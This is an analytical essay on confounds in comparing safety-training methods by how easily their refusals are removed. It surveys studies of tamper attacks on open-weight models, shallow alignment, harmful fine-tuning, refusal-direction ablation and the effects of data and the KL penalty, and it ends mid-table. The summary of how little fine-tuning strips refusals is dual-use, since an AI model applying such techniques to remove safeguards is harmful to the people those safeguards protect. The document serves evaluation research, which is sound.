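# Confounds in comparing alignment methods by how easily their safety is removed

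## What is compared, and what would make the comparison fair

Large language models learn to refuse harmful requests in a phase of training that follows their initial training on text. Developers can show the model example answers to imitate, train it on pairs of better and worse answers, or let it generate its own answers and reward the good ones. Researchers compare these methods by durability, meaning how well the refusals survive an attempt to remove them. They usually take models that companies have already released, apply the same attack to each, and count the harmful requests that each model then answers. But released models differ in far more than the training method. Any other difference that also affects durability is a confounder, and it can make equally durable methods appear to differ or reverse the true ranking.

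The question matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 of these models in nine ways. Every model had at least one weakness that let the attackers remove most of its refusals while largely keeping its general abilities. A developer choosing a training method would want to know whether any method makes this harder.

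### From pretraining to refusals

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not trained further. It does little reliably except continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a base model that, when asked for the capital of France, may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Post-training, which is all later training that shapes how a model answers, turns the base model into an assistant that replies and that declines some requests. In the classic recipe, from OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, developers first train the model to imitate example answers, then train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, and finally use reinforcement learning to train the first model against the second model's scores. Current recipes have more stages, and developers can add safety examples at any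 of them.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts, each paired with one finished answer. For a harmful prompt, the answer is a refusal written by a person or another model. Training raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it, by minimizing the sum of the tokens' negative log-probabilities. The data for plain SFT includes no examples of answers to avoid.

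Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a prompt *x*, a chosen answer *y_c* and a rejected answer *y_r*. In safety data the chosen answer to a harmful prompt would be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful reply. The loss for one such triple is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference model (typically the model as it stood before this stage), σ is the logistic function, and β governs how close the model stays to the reference. Only the margin between the two answers counts. Lambert notes that the probability of both answers often falls, that of the rejected one further, and that the practical effect of this is not well known.

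ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) uses the same triples but needs no reference model and no separate SFT stage. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) gives its loss as the SFT loss on the chosen answer plus a weighted term that shrinks as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. An ORPO model and an SFT model built from the same base therefore differ by that extra term and by the rejected answers, which only the ORPO model was trained on.

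Online reinforcement learning (online RL) starts from prompts alone. The model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The slightly changed model then generates new answers, and the process repeats. The objective is the expected reward, usually minus a KL penalty that keeps the model near a reference model. The reward encodes the safety policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the reward used in GPT-5's safety training at OpenAI. Each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, so a clearly unsafe answer gets zero reward however helpful it is.

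### Removing refusals, and why it can be easy

A removal attack is anything that makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. Some attacks train the model further on harmful examples, though even harmless ones can weaken refusals by accident. Others change the model's internal representations while it runs, for instance by deleting the direction in its activations associated with refusing. Prompting attacks leave the model unchanged and instead reword the request or set the opening words of the answer. Many prompting attacks also work on closed models, whereas directly changing weights or internal states requires open weights, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out. Some closed models can still be trained further, because their providers sell fine-tuning as a service.

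Such attacks can take little effort because refusals often depend on the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety training shallow when it changes the base model's output mainly over the first few tokens. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The corresponding base model, which had no safety training, answered harmfully 68.6% of the time. When the researchers forced its answers to start with "I cannot", the rate dropped to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot", to 2.1%. So the base model could already continue a refusal, and safety training only had to supply the opening. Consistent with this, the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models on harmful answers, which measures how much their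 predictions differ, was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps. Removing the model's safety this way also changed its output most in the opening tokens.

No method in the list obviously avoids the shortcut. People do not naturally write example answers that start to comply and then refuse, so SFT data rarely contain any. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalized for what would follow one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mechanical explanation for SFT and DPO. Once the first words of a refusal are in place, the base model already predicts the rest with some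 confidence, so later positions receive little gradient and the updates are concentrated at the start. The proof assumes near-certain prediction. Real models are much less confident than that, though their confidence does rise sharply after the opening.

If several methods share this weakness, the choice among them may explain only a small part of why one model's safety is harder to remove than another's. This is an inference, and alignment is not always shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before committing to an answer. The divergence caused by training was spread across that assessment and peaked near the decision. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings.

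### The target quantity

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard durable if changes to the weights cannot remove it, or can do so only with significantly more difficulty. They compare durable safeguards to burglar-resistant safes, where a TL-15 rating certifies that a safe holds out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common tools. Durability likewise means little without a stated attack and attack budget, meaning the data, training steps, attempts and tuning available to the attacker.

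The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. A low ASR after a strong attack indicates high durability. One can write it as a function of everything that goes into it:

$$ASR = f(m, d, s, b, h;\ a, j)$$

Here *m* is the training method, *d* the post-training data, *s* the strength of the training, *b* the base model and *h* the earlier stages the model has been through. After the semicolon come the attack *a*, with its budget, and the judge *j*. Anyone who asks whether method 1 gives more durable refusals than method 0 is asking for

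$$\Delta = f(m_1, d, s, b, h;\ a, j) - f(m_0, d, s, b, h;\ a, j)$$

which is the change in ASR if a developer had switched the method and left everything else alone. In medicine nobody can observe both terms for the same patient. Here a developer can train two copies of the same base model, which makes the quantity unusually accessible to anyone with the compute and the data.

Two released models give something else. Write *z* for the whole bundle of data, strength, base model and earlier stages. With the same attack and judge throughout, the observed gap splits into two parts:

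$$f(m_1, z_1) - f(m_0, z_0) = \underbrace{f(m_1, z_1) - f(m_0, z_1)}_{\text{effect of the method}} + \underbrace{f(m_0, z_1) - f(m_0, z_0)}_{\text{everything else}}$$

To measure the middle quantity, *f(m₀, z₁)*, someone would have to train the second company's model with the first company's method, and nobody has done so. Without that measurement or a good substitute, we can't tell from the gap how much the method contributed.

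Even a clean experiment measures Δ in only one setting, and Δ may differ in others. Hossain and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found signs of a difference in resistance to tampering, but the difference went in opposite directions for the Llama-3 and Qwen3 families, so an average over both would not describe either family.

The word "method" is also imprecise. Epidemiologists require that a treatment be specific enough for its effect to be well defined. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses the example of "starting breastfeeding", which may be exclusive or supplemented, and may last three months or much less. "Trained with RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is at least as vague. Some methods also need different data. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) took care to match their models'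 data. They gave their SFT models 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, but ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its training set had 11,179 prompts. They excluded online methods because they thought the loop of generating data and updating rewards would confound the comparison.

One could reply that this loop is part of what a developer chooses with online RL, so removing it would remove part of the treatment. Both readings are defensible, and the difference between them can be sizeable. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) measured it on a synthetic task unrelated to safety. GRPO beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which generates answers, keeps the good ones and applies SFT to them, by 10.9 percentage points. Using three rounds of sampling from the updated model instead of a single round recovered 3.2 of those points. Those 3.2 points can be attributed to the method or to the data, depending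 on how the terms are defined, so a comparison of durability has to state its definition before reporting results.

### Confounding, measurement bias and results for one attack

Confounding produces associations that are "real but not causal", according to *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies in medicine. It occurs when another factor is associated with both the exposure and the outcome. Suppose the companies that can afford online RL also collect more safety data. Their models' safety may then take longer to remove even if RL contributes nothing. Using a larger test set or repeating the attack would not correct this, because the difference between the models is real. Data, training strength, base model and earlier training stages can all be confounders. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, traces complaints about this problem, including entangled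 modelling choices and unequal training data, back to the early 2000s.

If every model faces the same attack and the same judge, neither varies with the training method, so neither can confound the comparison. They can still make the results misleading in other ways.

A ranking of alignment methods may hold only for the attack used to test them. One method might resist harmful fine-tuning better than another but resist prompting less well, and a study that used only fine-tuning would miss the second result. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that much work on tamper resistance has this limit, since people who host a model themselves can manipulate prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than retraining requires. Testing the same models with more attacks would fix this.

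A judge can bias the ranking if it errs more often on one method's outputs than on another's. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls such unequal errors differential misclassification, a systematic error that a larger study does not reduce. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that two systems with the same true rate of harmful answers can then get different ASRs from the same judge. They discuss prompting attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to fine-tuned models.

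### An invented example

Company A releases a model whose safety training used only SFT. Company B's model went through SFT, DPO and online RL. Both have about 8 billion parameters, and both refuse nearly every harmful request as released. A researcher fine-tunes each on the same 100 harmful examples with the same settings, then gives each 300 harmful requests and has the same judge score the answers. A's model ends at an ASR of 80% and B's at 50%. The table lists what an insider at both companies would know.

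| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Method | SFT | SFT, then DPO, then online RL |
| Safety data | 5,000 plain requests with refusals | 60,000 requests, many of them disguised |
| Training strength | One short run | Three stages, many more steps |
| Base model | Pretrained on unfiltered web text | Different architecture, dangerous material filtered out |
| Earlier stages | None | Training on long reasoning answers |
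| Answers after the attack | Short and direct | Long and full of caveats |

The researcher probably knows little beyond what is in the first row. Lambert observes that developers of the most complex models no longer publish full details of their training, and Hossain and colleagues list the safety training of the Mistral and Qwen models as unknown.

With 300 requests per model, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 23 to 37 points, so chance in the choice of requests is not a plausible explanation, but several others are. DPO and RL may have lowered the ASR by 30 points, with nothing else mattering. Or they may have had no effect, while the larger and more varied safety data lowered it by 20 points and the filtered pretraining text by 10. Or the extra data may have lowered it by 25 points and the longer training by 15, while DPO and RL made the refusals easier to remove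 and raised it by 10. In that last case, the company with the more durable model used the less durable method. Finally, if the judge overlooks harmful content among B's caveats, the true gap is smaller than 30 points.

Effects of this size are plausible. Nguyen and colleagues applied the same SFT, with the same data and settings, to several base models. Under a standard set of prompting attacks, the ASR was 34.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.4% for Qwen3-8B, a gap of 27 points with no difference in method. Smaller differences can be harder to notice. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gave the same DPO training to models that matched after SFT but had been trained on different text at the end of pretraining. One version's refusal rate fell by 9.1 percentage points and the other's by 6.8.

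Few organisations can run both a confounded comparison and a controlled one. OpenAI did so when it changed its safety training from refusing harmful requests outright to giving as much help as its policy allows. Yuan and colleagues compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5, which they say differ "along multiple axes". They also trained two smaller models with the same architecture, pretraining text and other training steps, so that only the safety training differed. The two comparisons showed broadly similar patterns, though they measured safety and helpfulness in ordinary use, not whether safety survives an attack. A comparison of released models can therefore get the direction of an effect right, but an outsider with access only to o3 and GPT-5 could not have checked that this one did.

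## Undisclosed and mismatched training data

Training data can change how durable a model's refusals are even when the training method stays the same, and outsiders can rarely see that data. Researchers who train their own models know what data they used, but SFT, preference methods and online RL each need a different kind, so "trained on the same data" can mean several things.

### What developers disclose

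*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. Twenty of the indicators cover how companies acquired and processed their training data and what it contains. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in the 2024 edition, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the indicators, which were rewritten and in several cases made stricter.

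Companies that release their models' weights scored higher for transparency on average than companies that don't, but their scores varied widely. IBM scored 95, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, according to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Meta and Alibaba make the Llama and Qwen models that appear throughout research on removing refusals. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases comes with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires.

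The index covers training data in general, so even a company with a good score may not have disclosed how many refusals it trained its model on, who wrote them, or what kinds of requests they answered. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. If one company's safety data included a public set of harmful requests, its model would probably do well on that set for reasons that have little to do with the training method.

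Fuller disclosure is possible, at least for a small model. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) published the code, data and logs for a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, so readers can check that its safety training used 1,539 refusals, 280 examples of helpful answers and 1,700 general examples.

### What data can do under a fixed method

Because companies do not publish their safety pipelines, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, built their own. They applied SFT to the Llama-2-7B base model, using 52,000 ordinary conversations plus a varying number of safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful prompt from BeaverTails, a public safety data set, with the answer Meta's own chat model gave. They then fine-tuned the resulting models again, on harmful or harmless data, and measured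 how often the models answered harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers for models trained on a random selection of the safety examples or on the full set.

| Safety examples | Before further fine-tuning | After 100 harmful examples | After 52,000 ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 75.3 | 55.3 |
| 1,000 | 21.7 | 76.3 | 56.3 |
| 5,000 | 6.7 | 66.7 | 41.3 |
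| About 7,700 | 3.3 | 64.0 | 32.3 |

All four models shared a base model and training method, but the rate after the harmful examples was 12 points lower with the full set of safety examples than with 1,000, and after the ordinary instructions it was 24 points lower. The model with 1,000 safety examples ended up no safer than the one with none. If one company had trained on the small set with SFT and another on the full set with DPO, an outsider could easily have credited DPO with a difference of 12 or 24 points.

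Whether more safety data made the refusals more durable depends partly on whether one looks at the increase in the rate or the final rate. The models with more safety data started from a lower rate. After the 100 harmful examples, the rate rose by 55 points for the model with 1,000 safety examples and by 61 points for the model with the full set, so the extra data did not help by that measure. The increase is a somewhat unfair measure, though, because even a model without safety training reached only about 75%, and a model that starts at 22% has less room to rise. Someone worried about misuse will care more about the final rate.

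Hsiung and colleagues mainly studied the similarity between the safety data and the data used in later fine-tuning. They ran every example through a chat model that had no safety training and recorded the model's internal state at the last token. They compared these states using cosine similarity and picked the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the later data and the 5,000 least similar. They expected refusals learned from a narrow set of examples to be most fragile when the later fine-tuning used similar data.

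The results mostly fit. After fine-tuning on the ordinary instructions, the model with similar safety data gave harmful answers 44.7% of the time, and the model with dissimilar data 39.7%. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the rates were 39.0% and 35.7%. For the larger Llama-2-13B, the gap on summaries was 10 points, but the models with similar data were already about 6 points worse on average before any further fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the order on the 7B model reversed, with 67.0% for similar data and 69.7% for dissimilar.

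The reported rates imply about 300 test requests, so a single gap would have to be roughly 8 points to be distinguishable from chance. The evidence that similarity matters is therefore many small gaps, mostly in the same direction. If the effect is real, then even when researchers compare released models by fine-tuning them all on the same attack data, the attack may do more damage to a model whose safety data happens to resemble it. Nobody outside the company can check for that resemblance without the safety data.

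The variety of the requests and the wording of the refusals probably matter too. If refusals depend on the first few words of an answer, as Qi and colleagues found for Llama-2-7B-Chat, then a data set in which every refusal opens with the same phrase encourages the model to learn that opening and change little else. Examples that first discuss what is wrong with the request might lead training to change more of the answer.

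The rest of the mixture can also change how often a model refuses. Menezes and colleagues kept the refusal examples, helpful examples and training recipe fixed, and varied only the share of general data, from 10% to 60%. The model refused 32.4% of harmless requests with 10% general data, 5.9% with 50% and 11.8% with 60%. It refused every harmful request in the test at shares up to 30%, and between 87.5% and 93.8% of them at higher shares.

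The tests used only 34 harmless requests, 16 harmful ones and one training run per setting. The drop from 100% to 87.5% is a difference of two requests. The fall in wrongful refusals, from 11 requests to 2, is harder to attribute to chance. Menezes and colleagues used direct requests and did not try to remove the refusals. Their scan therefore shows only that two developers with the same method and the same refusals could release models that refuse quite differently.

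### Four meanings of "the same data"

The obvious remedy is to train every model on the same data, but the methods do not take the same inputs.

| Method | Prompts | Answers in the data set | Information about quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Yes | One per prompt | Implied: this answer is worth imitating |
| DPO and ORPO | Yes | A chosen and a rejected one | Which of the two is better |
| Online RL | Yes | None, since the model generates them | A score for every generated answer |

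A researcher can match prompts, preferred answers, label information or tokens, and usually has to give up at least one of the four.

Suppose a safety data set has 5,000 harmful requests, each with a 50-token refusal and a 400-token harmful answer. SFT on the refusals uses 250,000 answer tokens. DPO on the pairs uses 2.25 million, nine times as many, and most of them are in the harmful answers. A researcher could match the token counts by adding 40,000 more requests with refusals to the SFT data, but SFT would then use nine times as many different requests as DPO. Training on the original 5,000 refusals nine times would keep the requests the same but risk overfitting.

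Researchers can match the preferred answers by using the same refusals as SFT targets and as the chosen answers in DPO. This is a sensible design, but DPO also trains on rejected answers. If the DPO model's safety then proves more durable, the cause could be either the form of the loss or the exposure to examples of what not to write. Online RL has no preferred answers to match unless someone first trains a model with RL and then uses its answers for SFT.

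Label information means the judgments about which answers are good. In online RL, these come through the reward. A researcher can train a reward model on the same pairs that DPO uses, so both methods use the same judgments. If a large model instead scores the answers against a written policy, the reward can include judgments that aren't in the pairs. Two experiments with identical prompts can therefore differ greatly in label information.

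Whether to match label information or text depends on the question. A developer who has paid for a fixed number of human judgments wants to know which method uses them best, and should match label information. Someone who wants to isolate the effect of the loss function should hold the text fixed as far as possible.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave both methods the same preference labels in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started every run from Tülu 2 13B, which is Llama 2 after SFT. For DPO they trained directly on a preference data set, and for PPO they used the same data set to train the reward model and supply the prompts. They cut the larger data sets to 60,908 pairs. PPO still had the additional answers that the model generated during training.

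Ivison and colleagues first kept DPO fixed and varied the data, using 14 preference data sets. The model's safety score, which combines a test for toxic text with a test that includes harmless requests, was 91.8 before this training and ranged from 58.1 to 93.1 after it. The two lowest scores came from data collected on Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers vote for the better of two answers. The researchers suggest that these volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. The other twelve data sets gave scores between 89.5 and 93.1.

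Then they compared the algorithms on five of the data sets. PPO scored 2.3 points higher on safety on average, but nearly all of that came from a single data set:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO and DPO were within a point of each other on four of the five data sets, but on Chatbot Arena, PPO did much less damage than DPO. The effect of the algorithm therefore depended on the data, and a study that used only one of these data sets could have found a large advantage for PPO or none. The choice of data also mattered more across all the skills in the evaluation, moving the average score of the DPO models by up to 9.5 points, while switching from DPO to PPO added 0.7 points.

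The models in this study are old and nobody attacked them, so the study offers no direct evidence about durability. It is still a good example of how to separate the effects of the training data from those of the algorithm.

### When the data changes along with the method

Nguyen and colleagues tried to do something similar for safety and to vary only the training objective. They fully fine-tuned three base models with SFT, with ORPO and with reasoning-augmented SFT, in which the example responses include reasoning about whether the request is safe before the answer or refusal. They then tested the models on StrongREJECT (420 harmful prompts, most of them disguised, for instance as role play or in a simple cipher) and on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. They also measured over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

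| Test and base model | Base model alone | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT ASR, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| StrongREJECT ASR, Gemma-2-9B | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| StrongREJECT ASR, Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| WildJailbreak ASR, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| WildJailbreak ASR, Gemma-2-9B | 59.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 3.4 |
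| WildJailbreak ASR, Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 |
| Over-refusal, Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Over-refusal, Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Over-refusal, Qwen3-8B | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

ORPO has the lowest ASR in all six comparisons, although its lead over reasoning-augmented SFT with Qwen3 on StrongREJECT is too small to be meaningful. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern, but the cause is less clear because the data differed between the methods in two ways.

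SFT and reasoning-augmented SFT use the same loss. Their training differs mainly in the text of the answers, which in the reasoning-augmented version includes reasoning written by GPT-4o. The fall from 34.3% to 6.7% on Llama is therefore better read as an effect of the data than of the training algorithm. The added text may also lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers at test time, and the researchers turned on Qwen3's thinking mode only for the reasoning-augmented version. On WildJailbreak, the reasoning made little difference to Llama and none to Qwen3.

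The internal measurements support this reading. Nguyen and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from each model, the direction in its activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In all three families, the directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. So changing the loss, even along with the data set, altered the refusal direction less than changing the text of the answers did. Nguyen and colleagues reasonably count the reasoning as part of the training method, but a developer could add the same reasoning to the chosen answers of a preference data set.

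The comparison of SFT with ORPO changes both the loss and the data, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the training data as fixed across methods. SFT used 20,000 prompts, of which 4,000 were safety prompts, while ORPO used its own set of 11,179. For ORPO, the researchers matched the 4,000 safety prompts with the original BeaverTails data, so safety prompts may have made up most or all of the set.

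The paper's appendix lists a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 128 and three passes through the data for every method. Because the datasets differ in size, this works out to about 469 updates for SFT and 262 for ORPO. ORPO did better with fewer updates, so longer training cannot explain its lead, but a larger share of safety data could.

The evidence for the data explanation is mixed. A model trained largely on refusals should refuse too many harmless prompts, yet the ORPO models refused fewer of them than the SFT models in all three families, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation. However, the ORPO version of Llama answered only 28.5% of a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly, against 35.5% for the SFT version and about 25% for guessing. Leaving out the 16,000 general instructions could cause such a loss, and a weaker model may give fewer harmful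 answers simply because it gives fewer useful ones. SFT on the chosen answers from ORPO's own data set would have helped to show whether the data or the method was responsible.

It is fair to conclude that ORPO trained on answer pairs resisted disguised prompts better than SFT trained on single answers, on three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. It is unknown how much of the gap comes from the odds-ratio term. The ranking may not hold under fine-tuning attacks, which Nguyen and colleagues did not test, and it does not include online RL.

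The order of two methods can also change from one model to the next. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) proposed a new safety method and used SFT and DPO as baselines, starting from models that companies had already safety-trained. Averaged over four prompting attacks, ASR on Llama-3.1-8B was 6.7% for DPO and 15.7% for SFT, but on Qwen-2.5-7B it was 32.4% for DPO and 25.7% for SFT.

Chua and colleagues trained SFT on the same data as their own method so that they could compare the two. The DPO baseline used 3,000 pairs from a different data set and about 188 training steps, while SFT ran for 4,000. Any difference between the SFT and DPO baselines could therefore come from the data or the twentyfold difference in steps, as well as from the methods themselves.

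In a more extreme case, DPO did not work at all for Menezes and colleagues. They tried it three times, over two generations of their model, with different pairs each time, and the model still complied with harmful requests after every attempt. The first set of pairs came from the harmful part of an existing Portuguese data set. For the second, the researchers paired the model's own harmful answers with refusals. The third was a collection of about 28,400 pairs from other developers.

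The second attempt succeeded by the usual training metrics, with the model ranking the refusal above the harmful answer in almost every training pair. But when it generated answers freely, it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. Menezes and colleagues explain that the DPO metric compares two finished answers, whereas the answer a user gets depends on which token the model picks first.

A rough calculation shows how much these can differ. In that run β was 0.1, and the reward for the chosen answers, which is β times the change in their log-probability, reached 0.85. The log-probability of a typical refusal therefore rose by 8.5, making the refusal about 5,000 times more likely. But if the refusal has 50 tokens and the increase is spread evenly, each token becomes only 19% more likely. If its opening word had a probability of 1%, that would rise to 1.2%, and the model would still almost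 always begin by complying.

SFT on written refusals then succeeded where DPO had failed. The final model refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests, compared with about 1–3% before the safety training. But the SFT data shared little with the DPO pairs. It consisted of refusals, helpful answers and general examples that the researchers had adjusted over three rounds, so the different results may come from the data rather than the training method.

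The DPO baseline of Chua and colleagues is also evidence against a general failure. With only 3,000 pairs, it cut the average ASR on Llama-3.1-8B from 43.0% to 6.7%. That model refused most direct requests before DPO, whereas the Portuguese model refused almost none. Preference pairs may work much better when the model already refuses some requests, because training can then strengthen those refusals.

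## Training compute and the strength of the KL penalty

Two developers can apply the same method to the same data and still release models whose refusals differ in durability, because one trained for longer or let the model move further from its starting point. Chua and colleagues, for instance, trained their SFT baseline for far longer than their DPO baseline. In online RL and DPO, the strength of the KL penalty also matters. Outsiders seldom know the number of training steps or the penalty strength for a released model.

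### What the penalty does

Written out, the online RL objective with its KL penalty is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, KL\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Here *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and β is the price of each unit of divergence. Lambert derives the solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

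where *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and this distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the match is the optimum. The best model therefore takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward.

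If a model can only refuse or comply with a harmful request, *Z(x)* cancels, and the log-odds of refusal (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of refusing to the probability of complying) rise by the difference in reward divided by β. Suppose the reference model refuses with probability 0.2, and refusal earns a reward of 1 and compliance 0.

| | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the log-odds of refusal | 4 | 10 |
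| Refusal rate after training | 93% | 99.98% |
| After an attack that lowers the log-odds by 4 | 20% | 99% |
| After an attack that lowers the log-odds by 10 | 0.06% | 20% |

The weaker attack returns the first model to its starting behavior but barely changes the second, even though both models came from the same algorithm, reward and reference model. If one company had released the first as a PPO model and another had released the second as a GRPO model, a researcher who attacked both could easily conclude that GRPO makes refusals more durable.

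This is an idealisation, because real models choose among a vast number of answers and training usually stops short of the optimum. A real attack also doesn't subtract the same amount from every model's log-odds. In the two-answer model, fine-tuning on compliant answers would lower the log-odds at nearly the same rate for both values of β as long as the model still mostly refused. But in a real network all the answers depend on shared weights, and the same number of attack steps may shift one model's log-odds much more than another's.

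### β in DPO, and training without β

DPO's β comes from the same formula. Lambert rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward, then substitutes it into a standard preference model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another is σ of the difference in reward. DPO's β therefore also sets how strongly training penalizes distance from the reference model, but the scale of the reward now comes from the preference data.

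This makes it hard to compare β across methods. If annotators choose the refusal in 73% of pairs, the implied reward difference is 1, as in the example above. If they choose it in 95%, the difference is 2.9, and with β = 0.25 the optimum adds almost 12 to the log-odds of refusal instead of 4.

If the refusal is the preferred answer in every pair, which is likely when a developer builds the pairs by matching refusals with harmful answers, DPO has no finite optimum. Its loss keeps falling as the margin between the two answers widens. β then mostly determines when the training signal fades. With β = 0.5, the weight on a pair drops below 5% once the margin in log-probability, relative to the reference model, exceeds about 6. With β = 0.1, this happens at about 30. Whether the model reaches these margins depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

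Plain SFT has no reference model in its loss. It minimizes the divergence between the data's distribution of answers and the model's, so if the data contain only refusals for harmful prompts, the optimum is to always refuse them, however far that is from the starting model.

Developers can still indirectly limit how far fine-tuning moves a model by stopping early, lowering the learning rate or training low-rank adapters (LoRA), small added matrices that hold all the changes while the original weights stay fixed. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, treat these choices as implicit limits on KL. When they fine-tuned safety-trained models at a constant learning rate on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the KL from the starting model grew steadily with the number of steps.

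A higher learning rate does not have quite the same effect as more steps, though. Raising it tenfold in the Alpaca experiment increased the KL and lowered safety only slightly, but badly damaged the model's helpfulness. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found that SFT typically needed the higher of two learning rates to do well on a new task, often with severe losses elsewhere. The lower rate led to smaller losses, but the model did not catch up on the new task even after ten passes through the data instead of two.

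### Equal β, equal compute and equal KL

"Equally strong training" can mean equal β, equal compute or equal measured KL. Matching one usually leaves the other two unequal.

Equal β means little unless the rewards are on the same scale, and SFT has no β to match.

Equal compute is a natural choice for a developer with a fixed budget, but compute is a poor guide to how far a model moves. Online RL spends much of its compute on generating and scoring answers. GRPO also learns from differences within a group of answers to the same prompt, so a group whose answers all earn the same reward provides no reward signal. If a model refuses 99% of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will be refusals in 92% of groups. GRPO would therefore slow down long before reaching the 99.98% in the example, while SFT could keep raising the probability of its refusals.

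In experiments by Sabbaghi and colleagues, the Qwen models started with higher rewards than the Mistral models, and those rewards varied less, which made the gradients smaller. The researchers trained Qwen for three passes through the data and Mistral for two, and used a learning rate three times as high for Qwen.

Matching models on measured KL comes closest to matching how far training moved them, but the measured value depends on which prompts the researcher uses and whether the divergence is averaged over tokens. A KL of 0.1 per token amounts to a total of 5 over a 50-token refusal and 40 over a 400-token answer.

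KL is also asymmetric, and the choice of direction can hide a large difference in durability. The next table adds a third model, trained with β = 0.05, to the two-answer example.

| | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the log-odds of refusal | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| KL from trained to reference model, as in the RL penalty | 1.27 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| KL from reference to trained model | 1.7 | 6.4 | 14.4 |

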